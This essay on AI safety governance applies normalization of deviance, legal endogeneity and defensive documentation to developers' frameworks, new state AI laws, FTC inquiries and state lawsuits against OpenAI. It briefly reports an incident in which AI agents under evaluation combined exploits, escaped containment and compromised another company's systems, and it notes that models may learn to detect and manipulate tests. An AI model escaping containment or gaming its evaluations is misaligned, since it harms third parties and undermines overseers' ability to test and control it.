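Wijen's dilemma makes the tests hard to improve from outside. If a framework specifies the exact tests and pass marks, an outsider can confirm that the company used them, but those tests will miss abilities that appear only in newer models, and the company could train its models to pass them. If the framework lets staff choose the tests, they can keep up with new dangers, but they can also choose tests that the model will pass. OpenAI's mix of preset scores and committee judgement is a sensible compromise, but outsiders have to trust the committee.

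The dilemma is probably milder for cybersecurity, where testers can watch whether a model breaks into a practice system, than for biological weapons, where nobody can safely run the full experiment.

A test can also be dangerous. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents undergoing evaluation combined several software exploits, escaped their containment and compromised another company's live systems. A checklist that recorded only whether the evaluation took place would not show this.

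### How repeated success can lower the standard

Barkett and colleagues go further and argue that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those same processes. They draw on the normalization of deviance, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. When an organization repeatedly departs from a safety norm and nothing bad happens, its members come to see the departure as normal, even if they are competent and sincere throughout.

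*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and had documented it openly. But NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold could make the seals fail, but they were overruled. Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof had by then reversed, so that engineers who wanted to delay had to prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show it was safe.

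A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time. Barkett and colleagues believe that AI developers also read too much into success when they treat an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. This inference is arguably even weaker for AI, because the next model is a different and usually more capable system.

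Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organization's division of work keeps safety information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything. Specialists each see part of a problem, and managers pass summaries up to other managers. Barkett and colleagues illustrate this with Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them systematically, so some warnings never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on them.

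The Nimrod case had both ordinary and structural secrecy. BAE's concealment of its unfinished work was ordinary secrecy, while the separation between the crews and the people who wrote the safety case was structural. At an AI developer, an evaluator might note that a test ran on an early version of a model. If a colleague then shortened the note for a report, the committee might see only a reassuring score, even though all three had done their jobs.

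### How much three disasters can tell us

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters (the other is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019) because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. To learn how often, we would also need to study organizations that had tight deadlines and a long run of successes but no disaster.

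A review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail found normalization of deviance in all five industries. This makes it more plausible that AI developers are prone to it too. But if most organizations that handle serious risks normalize deviance, and few of them have disasters, then finding it at a developer is only weak evidence that the developer will have one.

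The claim about completed processes also fits some cases better than others. It fits *Challenger* well, because the engineers objected and managers overruled them, both through the proper channels. It fits Three Mile Island less well. By Barkett and colleagues' own account, the operators' habits had moved far from the formal procedures, which is closer to policy-practice decoupling.

The evidence from AI developers themselves is even thinner. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those departures matter, but they are weak evidence of structural secrecy, since leaders may have heard the concerns and disagreed.

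The Astra episode counts against the strongest version of the argument, because OpenAI paused some training before it had firm proof of the danger. The warning reached people who could act, and this time the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to go ahead. But this was a single decision, and OpenAI made it shortly after the Hugging Face incident, when caution was unusually easy to defend.

For a better test in the future, Barkett and colleagues propose tracking how developers revise their frameworks. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, but if they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. Anthropic's move away from its original commitment to pause looks more like drift, particularly because its remaining commitment to delay depends on how far behind its competitors are. But a company that had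 learned that its first rules were unworkable might have made the same change, so telling the two apart will take a longer series of revisions from several developers.

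## How do companies come to shape what the law counts as compliance?

A law could stop developers from loosening their safety frameworks whenever a competitor catches up. But legislators and judges would then have to decide what a careful developer does, and the obvious guide is what developers already do. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, studied how this happened in American employment law. She called it legal endogeneity, the process by which regulated organizations come to shape what counts as compliance with the law.

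Meyer and Rowan wrote mostly about organizations that conform to other people's expectations. In Edelman's theory, companies also help create those expectations, so a procedure that began as an employer's guess about how to satisfy the law can become the legal standard.

### From a vague law to a legal defence

An example of how the theory works is the grievance procedure, a formal way for employees to complain to their company and get a decision.

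The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers in very general terms. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) points out that neither the Act nor the related statutes explicitly required any particular office or procedure. Employers therefore had good reason to look compliant but little guidance on how.

Many employers responded to civil rights law by copying the forms of law. A grievance procedure, for example, resembles a court, with rules, a hearing and a ruling. Edelman (1990) argued in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* that civil rights law had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees spread as a result. The pressure was greater on employers that were large, close to the public sector or had a separate personnel department. Edelman calls such a procedure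 a symbolic structure because it signals compliance whether or not it is effective.

Professionals then spread these structures from one employer to the next. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, explains that executives understood little about what the law required, so personnel managers and diversity experts could exaggerate the legal risk to get them to buy compliance measures. Lawyers assured clients that the measures would protect them in court. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) calls the grievance procedure a "rational myth," a term that echoes Meyer and Rowan.

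The aims of the law also changed inside companies. A manager whose job is to keep the workplace running smoothly may treat a complaint about racism as a personality clash. Companies also stretched the idea of diversity to cover things like styles of dress, according to Krieger and colleagues. Edelman calls this change the managerialization of law. It allows a company to resolve a complaint to its own satisfaction without anyone deciding whether discrimination took place.

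Eventually an employee sues, and the company's lawyer cites the grievance procedure in its defence. According to Dobbin, judges at first mentioned such procedures occasionally, then began to treat them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in two harassment cases. Under those rulings, an employer could escape liability in some cases by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Congress had never required a grievance procedure, but 34 years after the Civil Rights Act, employers without one took a legal risk. This gave employers a further reason to adopt one, whether or not their employees dared to use it.

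Dobbin sees the same pattern in financial regulation. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies around 2000, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hold executives to account. Companies proposed ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants wrote generic guidelines that had little force.

### How judges treated the procedures

The best evidence for the theory concerns judges. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a formal structure that an employer had not discriminated. Krieger and colleagues later used the same sample to study which side won.

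To build the sample, the researchers put about 51,000 opinions in order of date and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each one and recorded how the judge had treated any of 45 kinds of structure, including grievance procedures, antidiscrimination policies and formal evaluations. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination in any of these ways:

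- without considering whether the structure was adequate
- while calling it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not
- while admitting that it was inadequate

The first kind occurred in *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984). An employee said he had lost his job because of his race, and the trial court agreed. The appeals court reversed the decision, partly because he had not used the company's grievance procedure, which the personnel director had told him would be "useless." The appeals court also did not question the company's claim that the dismissal was part of a workforce reduction, although he was the only person to lose a job.

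*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an example of the third kind. The company's harassment policy directed the employee to report first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and included no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these facts but still ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do."

A judge who examined a structure and approved of it did not count as deferring. In one such case, a school district had given a teacher a series of warnings before dismissing him. The judge checked whether the district had properly followed its discipline policy, found that it had, and ruled against the teacher.

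The employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of such a victory by about two-thirds, after the researchers allowed for the type of court, the type of claim and the characteristics of the person suing. An employee who would otherwise have had a 43% chance would therefore have had about a 20% chance, compared with about 19% if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. So an unexamined structure helped an employer almost as much as one that a judge had found adequate.

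Judges also deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. In the trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the study found no deference before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to an employer's procedures when plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as whether the employer intended to discriminate. Judges have to infer intent from indirect signs, and a tidy set of procedures suggests that the employer acts for good reasons.

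### Did the judges have good reason to defer?

The employers with procedures may have discriminated less. A judge might also skip the scrutiny because a claim was obviously weak, or because the employee had never challenged the procedure. Deference would then accompany employers' victories without causing them. Krieger and colleagues controlled for many features of each case, but not for the strength of the evidence. They recorded whether judges examined a structure but not whether the judges were right about it, so the study cannot show how many of the winning employers had discriminated.

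Some of the results are hard to explain this way. The pattern held in comparisons of opinions by the same judge, so it does not simply reflect a group of judges who favored employers. It was also stronger among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. And it held in 450 opinions on whether to decide a case for the employer without a trial. The law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee at that stage, and inferring fairness from a procedure is such an inference.

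Krieger and colleagues think that judges often do this without noticing. They cite experiments by Kaiser and others in which white people and men read about imaginary companies. The participants judged companies with diversity programs to be fair to minorities and women, even when the descriptions included facts showing otherwise.

Krieger and colleagues admit they cannot tell whether deference led judges to rule for employers or whether judges cited the procedures to justify decisions they had already made. They argue that this matters little, because either way other employers learn from the published opinion that an ineffective procedure will protect them. That is a good defence of the theory about how law changes, but it does not settle how many employees lost cases they should have won, which probably depends on the mix of deference and weak claims.

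Another objection is that some symbolic structures work. Krieger and colleagues themselves note that hiring and promotion plans with goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and several other common measures did little. Dobbin agrees that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity, but says they persist because of evidence "that they work in court."

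In a symposium on *Working Law*, Albiston's essay, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), considers when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reforms could limit endogeneity, the process by which companies shape the law that governs them. Stryker, in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), argues that managerialization, the reworking of legal ideas to fit managerial goals, does not always harm equality at work, but that market pressures and conventional ideas about law usually make it do so. Stryker adds that these pressures and ideas also block reforms that would make judges less deferential.

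Most of the theory holds despite these objections. If some procedures work and others don't, judges have more reason to check which kind they are dealing with. Such checks can be fairly simple. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman said that her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex, and the company cited its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her after finding that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion would not have broken it anyway.

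### The same process in privacy law

Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, extended Edelman's theory in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that stronger privacy laws had done little to strengthen protection, because companies had handed compliance to professionals and software vendors who saw the law from the company's point of view. Policies, assessments, training and audit trails then took the place of limits on what companies did with personal data.

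The people who design compliance software can in effect decide what the law requires. Suppose a company wants to collect its customers' locations. Its software checks for a privacy policy, a responsible officer and a completed risk assessment. The company has all three, so the software marks the project as compliant, although nobody has asked whether the company needs the locations.

In privacy law, unlike employment law, legislators wrote some of the procedures into the law itself. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires an impact assessment before some risky uses of personal data. Companies still largely decide what a good assessment contains. Waldman's evidence is mainly qualitative and, unlike the employment studies, does not measure the effect on court decisions. It is more useful for showing how compliance professionals can change the meaning of a law long before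 a case reaches a judge.

### What the AI laws took from developers

In employment law, companies supplied the procedures after the statute passed, while AI companies largely had procedures before a statute required them. The grievance procedure took 34 years to enter the law. California's governor signed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, in September 2025, only two years after the first framework appeared.

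*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and other proposals up to June 2026. It found the same four duties in all nine: developers must have a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. In the American states, the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

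The table covers the three state laws, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

| Measure | What it takes from developers' practice | What it adds from outside |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework with thresholds and safeguards that the developer chooses | A duty to publish and follow the framework, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, and fines |
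| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A similar framework | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A framework, risk assessments and safeguards | A wider range of harms, and incident deadlines that depend on severity |
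| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams | Outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines and fines in the RAISE Act, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed under the Accord to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards are due a month later. Who writes them will matter a great deal, because an auditor with no outside standard can only check a company against its own promises.

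SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. A developer can no longer drop its framework or quietly ignore it. But it still decides which test results count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. A developer could therefore weaken its safeguards and still comply with this part of the law, as long as it followed the weaker ones.

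SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards, and "industry-consensus best practices." If most developers settle on a weak test for biological weapons, that test may become the best practice the law refers to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a related point about private companies that copy public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about online content, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public debate. Similarly, a developer's review committee can apply a threshold fairly without giving the public any say in where it is set.

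Legislators have tried to go further by requiring outside evaluation. The first version of the RAISE Act included this requirement, but opponents fought it fiercely, and the law the governor signed left it out. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it uses outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement. CSIS also notes that the newer state bills it examined dropped the "kill switch," a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which had been one of the most controversial parts of California's earlier bill, SB 1047.

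Ordinary lobbying could explain much of this without Edelman's theory. A company that opposes an audit and gets it removed has won a political fight without changing anyone's idea of compliance. The theory helps more in explaining why the framework became the starting point for nearly every bill, including those that companies disliked. But METR and the governments at the Seoul summit had also promoted the idea, so companies were not its only source. CSIS calls the process a "complex coevolution" of governments and companies.

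Legislators may also have had good reasons to borrow from companies' frameworks. Few people outside the labs knew how to test a frontier model in 2025, and a law that required specific tests might have been out of date within months. A requirement to follow a published framework at least gives regulators something to enforce. Edelman's work suggests that the danger comes later, if people start treating the framework as proof of safety.

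### How far AI has followed Edelman's path

The law is ambiguous in the way Edelman describes. The state laws define a catastrophe with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage under SB 53, but they do not specify how much protection is enough. Developers have also built symbolic structures, in Edelman's neutral sense of the term, since a safety committee signals compliance whether or not it ever stops a release.

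Professionals have begun to spread these structures, though the evidence for this is thinner. Law firms already publish guides to the new statutes, and the Illinois law and the Accord will create more work for auditors. The same few firms may end up advising or auditing several developers, which would quickly spread both good and bad methods.

One early sign that legal aims are turning into management aims is OpenAI's second framework, which covers its legal duties. We cannot tell from the existence of a separate compliance document whether it is a sensible way to keep legal drafting out of technical decisions, or whether it lets a legal team satisfy regulators while the important decisions are made elsewhere, as with the audit departments that Bromley and Powell described.

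Legislatures have already deferred to developers in one way, by writing statutes that let them set their own thresholds. The EU's AI Act instead allows developers of the most powerful models to rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the present Code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, so the standard does not come from the companies alone. Regulators can still ask whether a developer has done what the Code requires. If they accept a well-written framework without looking at the tests behind it, they will be deferring in Edelman's sense.

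Judicial deference to developers' safety procedures is best treated as a prediction. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so there is no long series of decisions to study as Edelman did. Deference would most likely arise in a negligence case in which a model has helped someone cause serious harm and the developer cites its framework as evidence of reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this kind of evidence. Its final text made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, along with how faithfully the developer had followed the protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, but it made none of these conclusive.

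That approach would have rewarded a developer for having a better protocol than its competitors, but it would also have made the competitors' practices part of the standard. American negligence law addressed that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the company liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI developers whose frameworks all left out an obvious test.

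Edelman's findings give reasons to expect that courts will defer to AI developers' safety procedures, and reasons to expect that they won't. How safe a model was before an accident is hard to observe, much like an employer's intent, which should make judges more inclined to rely on visible procedures. But the party suing may have far more power than a dismissed employee. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the victim of a major cyberattack might be a bank with its own experts. Such a party could demand the test results and ask why the committee had approved the release. An individual user with a smaller claim would find that much harder, so courts will probably defer first in such cases.

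## Does the paperwork manage the danger or the company's exposure to blame?

A developer that expects to defend its safety framework in court can use a thorough safety report to help it find out what its model might do and to help it avoid blame if the model hurts someone. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, the accounting professor Michael Power (2004) called the second use secondary risk management, meaning that it manages the risk of blame rather than the danger itself.

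Power's first example was auditing. An auditor's main task is to catch serious errors in a company's accounts. By 2004, audit firms were also worrying about clients who might cost them money or damage their reputation, and this affected which clients they accepted. A firm that turns away a doubtful client protects itself but doesn't make the client's accounts more accurate.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. It counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and excludes measures that merely transfer the risk to someone else. By that standard, a developer's insurance against lawsuits is not mitigation, because it does not make the model any safer.

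Power's argument builds on his earlier book *The Audit Society* (1997), which described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to institutions like hospitals and universities. Organizations built systems that auditors could check, such as a university's procedure for reviewing its lecturers. These systems also produce the records a company needs to defend itself when someone accuses it of carelessness.

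### How fear of blame changes what experts write

An expert's reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong, and it may then look careless to the people deciding whether to blame her, because they know what happened next. She cannot guarantee that she will be right, but she can protect herself from blame by following every prescribed step, keeping a record of it, and wording her conclusion so that nobody can hold her to it.

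Power gives the example of references for university students, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to check applicants instead. He also mentions new British rules against money laundering, which the press expected to prompt many "defensive" reports by accountants and lawyers. A professional who reports every odd transaction is safe from blame, but investigators have more reports to read and less idea which ones matter.

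Most of the rules behind this behavior are reasonable individually. Power objects that together they lead experts to keep their real opinions to themselves or express them in coded language, surrounded by disclaimers.

Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a biologist tests a model and privately thinks it could help someone make a weapon. In a report that a court may one day read, she writes that the results do not establish a significant increase in risk under the conditions tested. The sentence is true, but a committee could read it as reassurance. She might also run the ten tests on her checklist and skip an eleventh she thinks is more revealing, because a bad result would create a record of a problem that nobody had planned to fix.

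Power's argument is an essay, not a measurement. It is based partly on twenty years of accountancy magazines, and he called his own observations impressionistic. He conceded that outside pressure helps keep professional work up to standard. He also doubted that liability law was the main cause of defensive habits, because they had become part of how organizations operate and changing the law would reduce them only slightly. If he is right about that, protecting AI developers from lawsuits would not be enough to make their safety reports franker.

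### Four signs, and what they suggest about Anthropic's Risk Reports

The same document can serve both purposes, so we can rarely call one purely defensive. Power's examples suggest four signs of which purpose dominates, though he does not list them himself.

| Sign | Managing the danger | Managing blame |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the document | People who can change the model or stop the release | Mainly lawyers, regulators and journalists |
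| Whether it can deliver bad news | Its writers are free to conclude that the company should not go ahead | It ends in approval whatever the tests find |
| When people write it | Before the decision | After the decision, to justify it |
| How it hedges | It explains what is uncertain and why | Its disclaimers would fit any model |

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 requires regular Risk Reports, which makes it a useful provision to try them on.

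The report goes to the chief executive and the responsible officer, who can act on it. Outside reviewers see it with few or no redactions, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence about AI. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version. Publication is good for accountability, but the writers therefore know that a hostile lawyer may read their work.

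Anthropic's report has to give the company's reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and in principle Anthropic could conclude that they don't. It has published some unwelcome conclusions before. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It would be much harder for the company to publish a conclusion that the risks of a model already on sale outweighed its benefits.

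Timing is the weakest point. The regular reports mostly cover models that Anthropic has already released, so it writes much of each report after making the decisions discussed there. The separate analysis for a significantly more capable model comes closer to the decision, but an outsider would still need to see the dates of the drafts to know whether Anthropic used the analysis to decide or wrote it afterwards to explain the decision.

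The policy also contains many hedges. Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" that it will keep meeting its recommended standard against sabotage by AI systems, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This hedge is useful because it gives readers a specific reason to distrust a good test result. Counting the hedges in a safety document therefore reveals little unless one also considers what information each one provides.

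The provision looks more like an attempt to manage the danger than the blame, though there is some doubt about the timing. Anthropic has also put legal duties that differ from the policy in separate documents. This may reduce the pressure to write the policy like a legal brief, but a court could still read both.

### Avoiding written policies

Fear of blame can also lead an organization to write less down. The companies in the buyback study had a policy that they did not fully carry out. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, American Business Review, 2026) looks at organizations that do the reverse, carrying out a practice but avoiding a formal policy on it.

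Desai studied community policing, in which officers work closely with local residents, by following American law enforcement agencies over time. Outsiders can see whether officers are doing this, so an agency cannot easily fake it. But a written policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to change or drop.

Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have formal policies on it. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures and so needed more flexibility. Desai found no support for another prediction, that powerful outside groups could push agencies to adopt policies more quickly as the practice became common.

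Legal exposure could give AI developers the same reason to keep their options open. Suppose a developer always tests a model for four weeks before release. If its framework requires the four weeks, releasing after three is a breach that a regulator can punish and a plaintiff can quote, so a cautious lawyer would recommend leaving the rule out. The models would be equally safe this year, but nothing would stop the company from shortening the tests next year, and it would give up whatever good an ambitious commitment might do.

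Anthropic's policy is partly like this. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it is free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to, but it has mostly not promised to pause. It also describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments."

Anthropic's stated reason for this is competition, not fear of lawsuits. If one developer paused alone, it says, less careful competitors would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts." That is close to Power's complaint about rules, and it is a reason to drop a bad requirement even without the threat of a lawsuit. The main rewrite also came about three months before the first state sued OpenAI.

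Desai's result may not carry over well to AI. Police agencies are public bodies, and the theory is about practices that outsiders can observe. The theory fits an AI developer's public delays and outside reviews better than its internal tests, which the company can usually keep private. California's SB 53 also prevents a large developer from dropping its framework, though the developer can promise less in it.

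### The federal inquiry and the state lawsuits

The legal risk became more concrete in 2026. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. That would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations. If those include the groups that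 test models, the testers will have a reason to write defensively too.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A company can break the law on deception without hurting anyone. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC asks whether a claim or an omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer would therefore need evidence of isolation before telling business customers that its agents run in "isolated" environments.

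Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence and suicide and gave dangerous medical advice, with particular attention to children. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

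Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The states' claims are allegations, and OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for young people, such as parental controls, and would keep improving them.

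Much of the evidence in these cases comes from OpenAI's own words. The states say OpenAI broke its pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, and they cite its admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Florida, which sued in June, quoted the company's preparedness team as admitting that testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, was "squeezed," according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported that Iowa's attorney general, when announcing her state's lawsuit, criticized chief executive Sam Altman for saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

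Power wanted people to be able to speak openly about the possibility of failure. Altman did so, and his words were used against him. Other executives may conclude that they should say less. But silence is risky too, because Florida also accuses OpenAI of concealing risks and suppressing internal warnings. In August, a coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face incident and not to punish whistleblowers. This makes existing warnings harder to hide, but employees can still avoid putting new ones in writing.

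### When fear of blame pays for safety work

A good reply to Power is that a company afraid of blame may decide that the easiest way to avoid it is not to hurt anyone. Whether fear of blame has this effect depends on what the law punishes.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. If the company must pay for any harm the model causes, its expected cost is $20 million. Better safeguards would cost $6 million and save $10 million by halving the chance of harm, so the company would buy them. It would have no financial reason to keep better records, because they wouldn't reduce the damages it expects to pay.

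Now suppose that courts accept good records as a defence. By spending $1 million on records, the company can halve its chance of having to pay, which cuts its expected cost to $10 million. The safeguards would then save only another $5 million and still cost $6 million, so the company buys the records and skips the safeguards, although the danger has not changed. It therefore matters a great deal whether judges check what a company's procedures do in practice.

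Under deception law, a company accused of exaggerating its safety can make the claim true or stop making it, but only the first makes anyone safer. The company can't always avoid trouble by not investigating risks, though, because the FTC's long-standing policy on unfair practices also mentions sellers who fail to generate critical information.

Companies do sometimes change their products under legal pressure, but the new features can be as ceremonial as a report. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers the same month, two months after Florida sued. The watchdog group Common Sense Media later found that some of the teen version's protections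 did not work as intended.

Power also accepted that managing reputation and managing danger can be the same thing for an organization whose main asset is its reputation. This is partly true of AI developers, because a disaster that people traced to a model would be terrible for its maker. But a developer can protect its reputation without reducing the danger when nobody can trace the harm, for instance if an attacker never reveals which model helped. Concern for reputation also gives a developer too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Fear of blame is therefore likely to protect teenagers using a chatbot more than the potential victims of a rare catastrophe.

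### How to tell which effect is larger

The most useful evidence would come from comparing what companies write with how their models behave. Suppose that before the lawsuits, a developer's staff recorded 20 adverse findings a year and independent testers found 10 serious flaws in its released models. A year later, the staff record only 5 findings. If the testers now find 3 flaws, the models have probably improved, but if they still find 10, the staff have probably stopped looking for problems or stopped recording them. The testers would have to choose their own tests and keep them secret so that the company could not prepare.

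Internal drafts from court cases may provide another kind of evidence. They could show whether a warning became vaguer after lawyers reviewed it, and whether engineers fixed the problem anyway. But lawsuits mostly expose companies that are already in trouble, so these records would not be typical.

Researchers could also look at how companies spend their money. If fear of blame prompts real safety work, spending on safeguards should rise after a company becomes easier to sue, and the harms covered by the lawsuits should become rarer. If it mostly prompts companies to protect themselves legally, the growth should be in legal review and documentation. Serious dangers that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit would be particularly informative to track, since a company that cares mainly about blame would neglect those first.

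A single cautious decision is harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model in late September over safety concerns. The company was already facing Florida's lawsuit, so it may have feared harm from the model, the lawsuits or both. If the delay gave engineers time to fix a real flaw, it made users safer whatever the motive.

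## Do corporate compliance programs reduce wrongdoing?

Since 1991, American judges have been able to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance program, a set of procedures for preventing and detecting crime by its own staff. Most large companies now have such a program, but there is little good evidence that these programs reduce crime.

### The usual program and the reward for it

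In a typical compliance program, the company writes a code of conduct, trains employees in it, runs a hotline for reporting violations, puts a senior officer in charge and audits for misconduct. AI developers have adopted close equivalents. Anthropic, for example, has a responsible officer, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and a yearly outside check.

The model for corporate compliance programs came from military contractors. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec recounts that a whistleblower exposed fraud and kickbacks in the industry in the mid-1980s. Fifty-five contractors then agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, which largely kept regulators away. Their representatives later testified before the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines for federal judges. The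 Commission's 1991 guidelines for organizations closely resembled the contractors' agreement. As with the grievance procedures that Edelman studied, a practice that companies had designed became part of the law.

Under the guidelines, a judge starts with a base fine, often the gain from the crime or the loss it caused, and multiplies it:

*fine = base fine × multiplier*

The multiplier ranges from 0.05 to 4, depending on a culpability score. A company starts with five points, gains points for factors such as senior managers taking part in the crime, and loses three for an effective compliance program. If the base fine were $10 million and nothing else affected the score, the program would lower the fine range by 60%, from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

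Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, found that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in the 30 years to 2021 and gave only 11 of them this discount. About 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and about 90% had no program. Krawiec explains that large companies can usually negotiate a settlement or plea, and that their programs help them do so.

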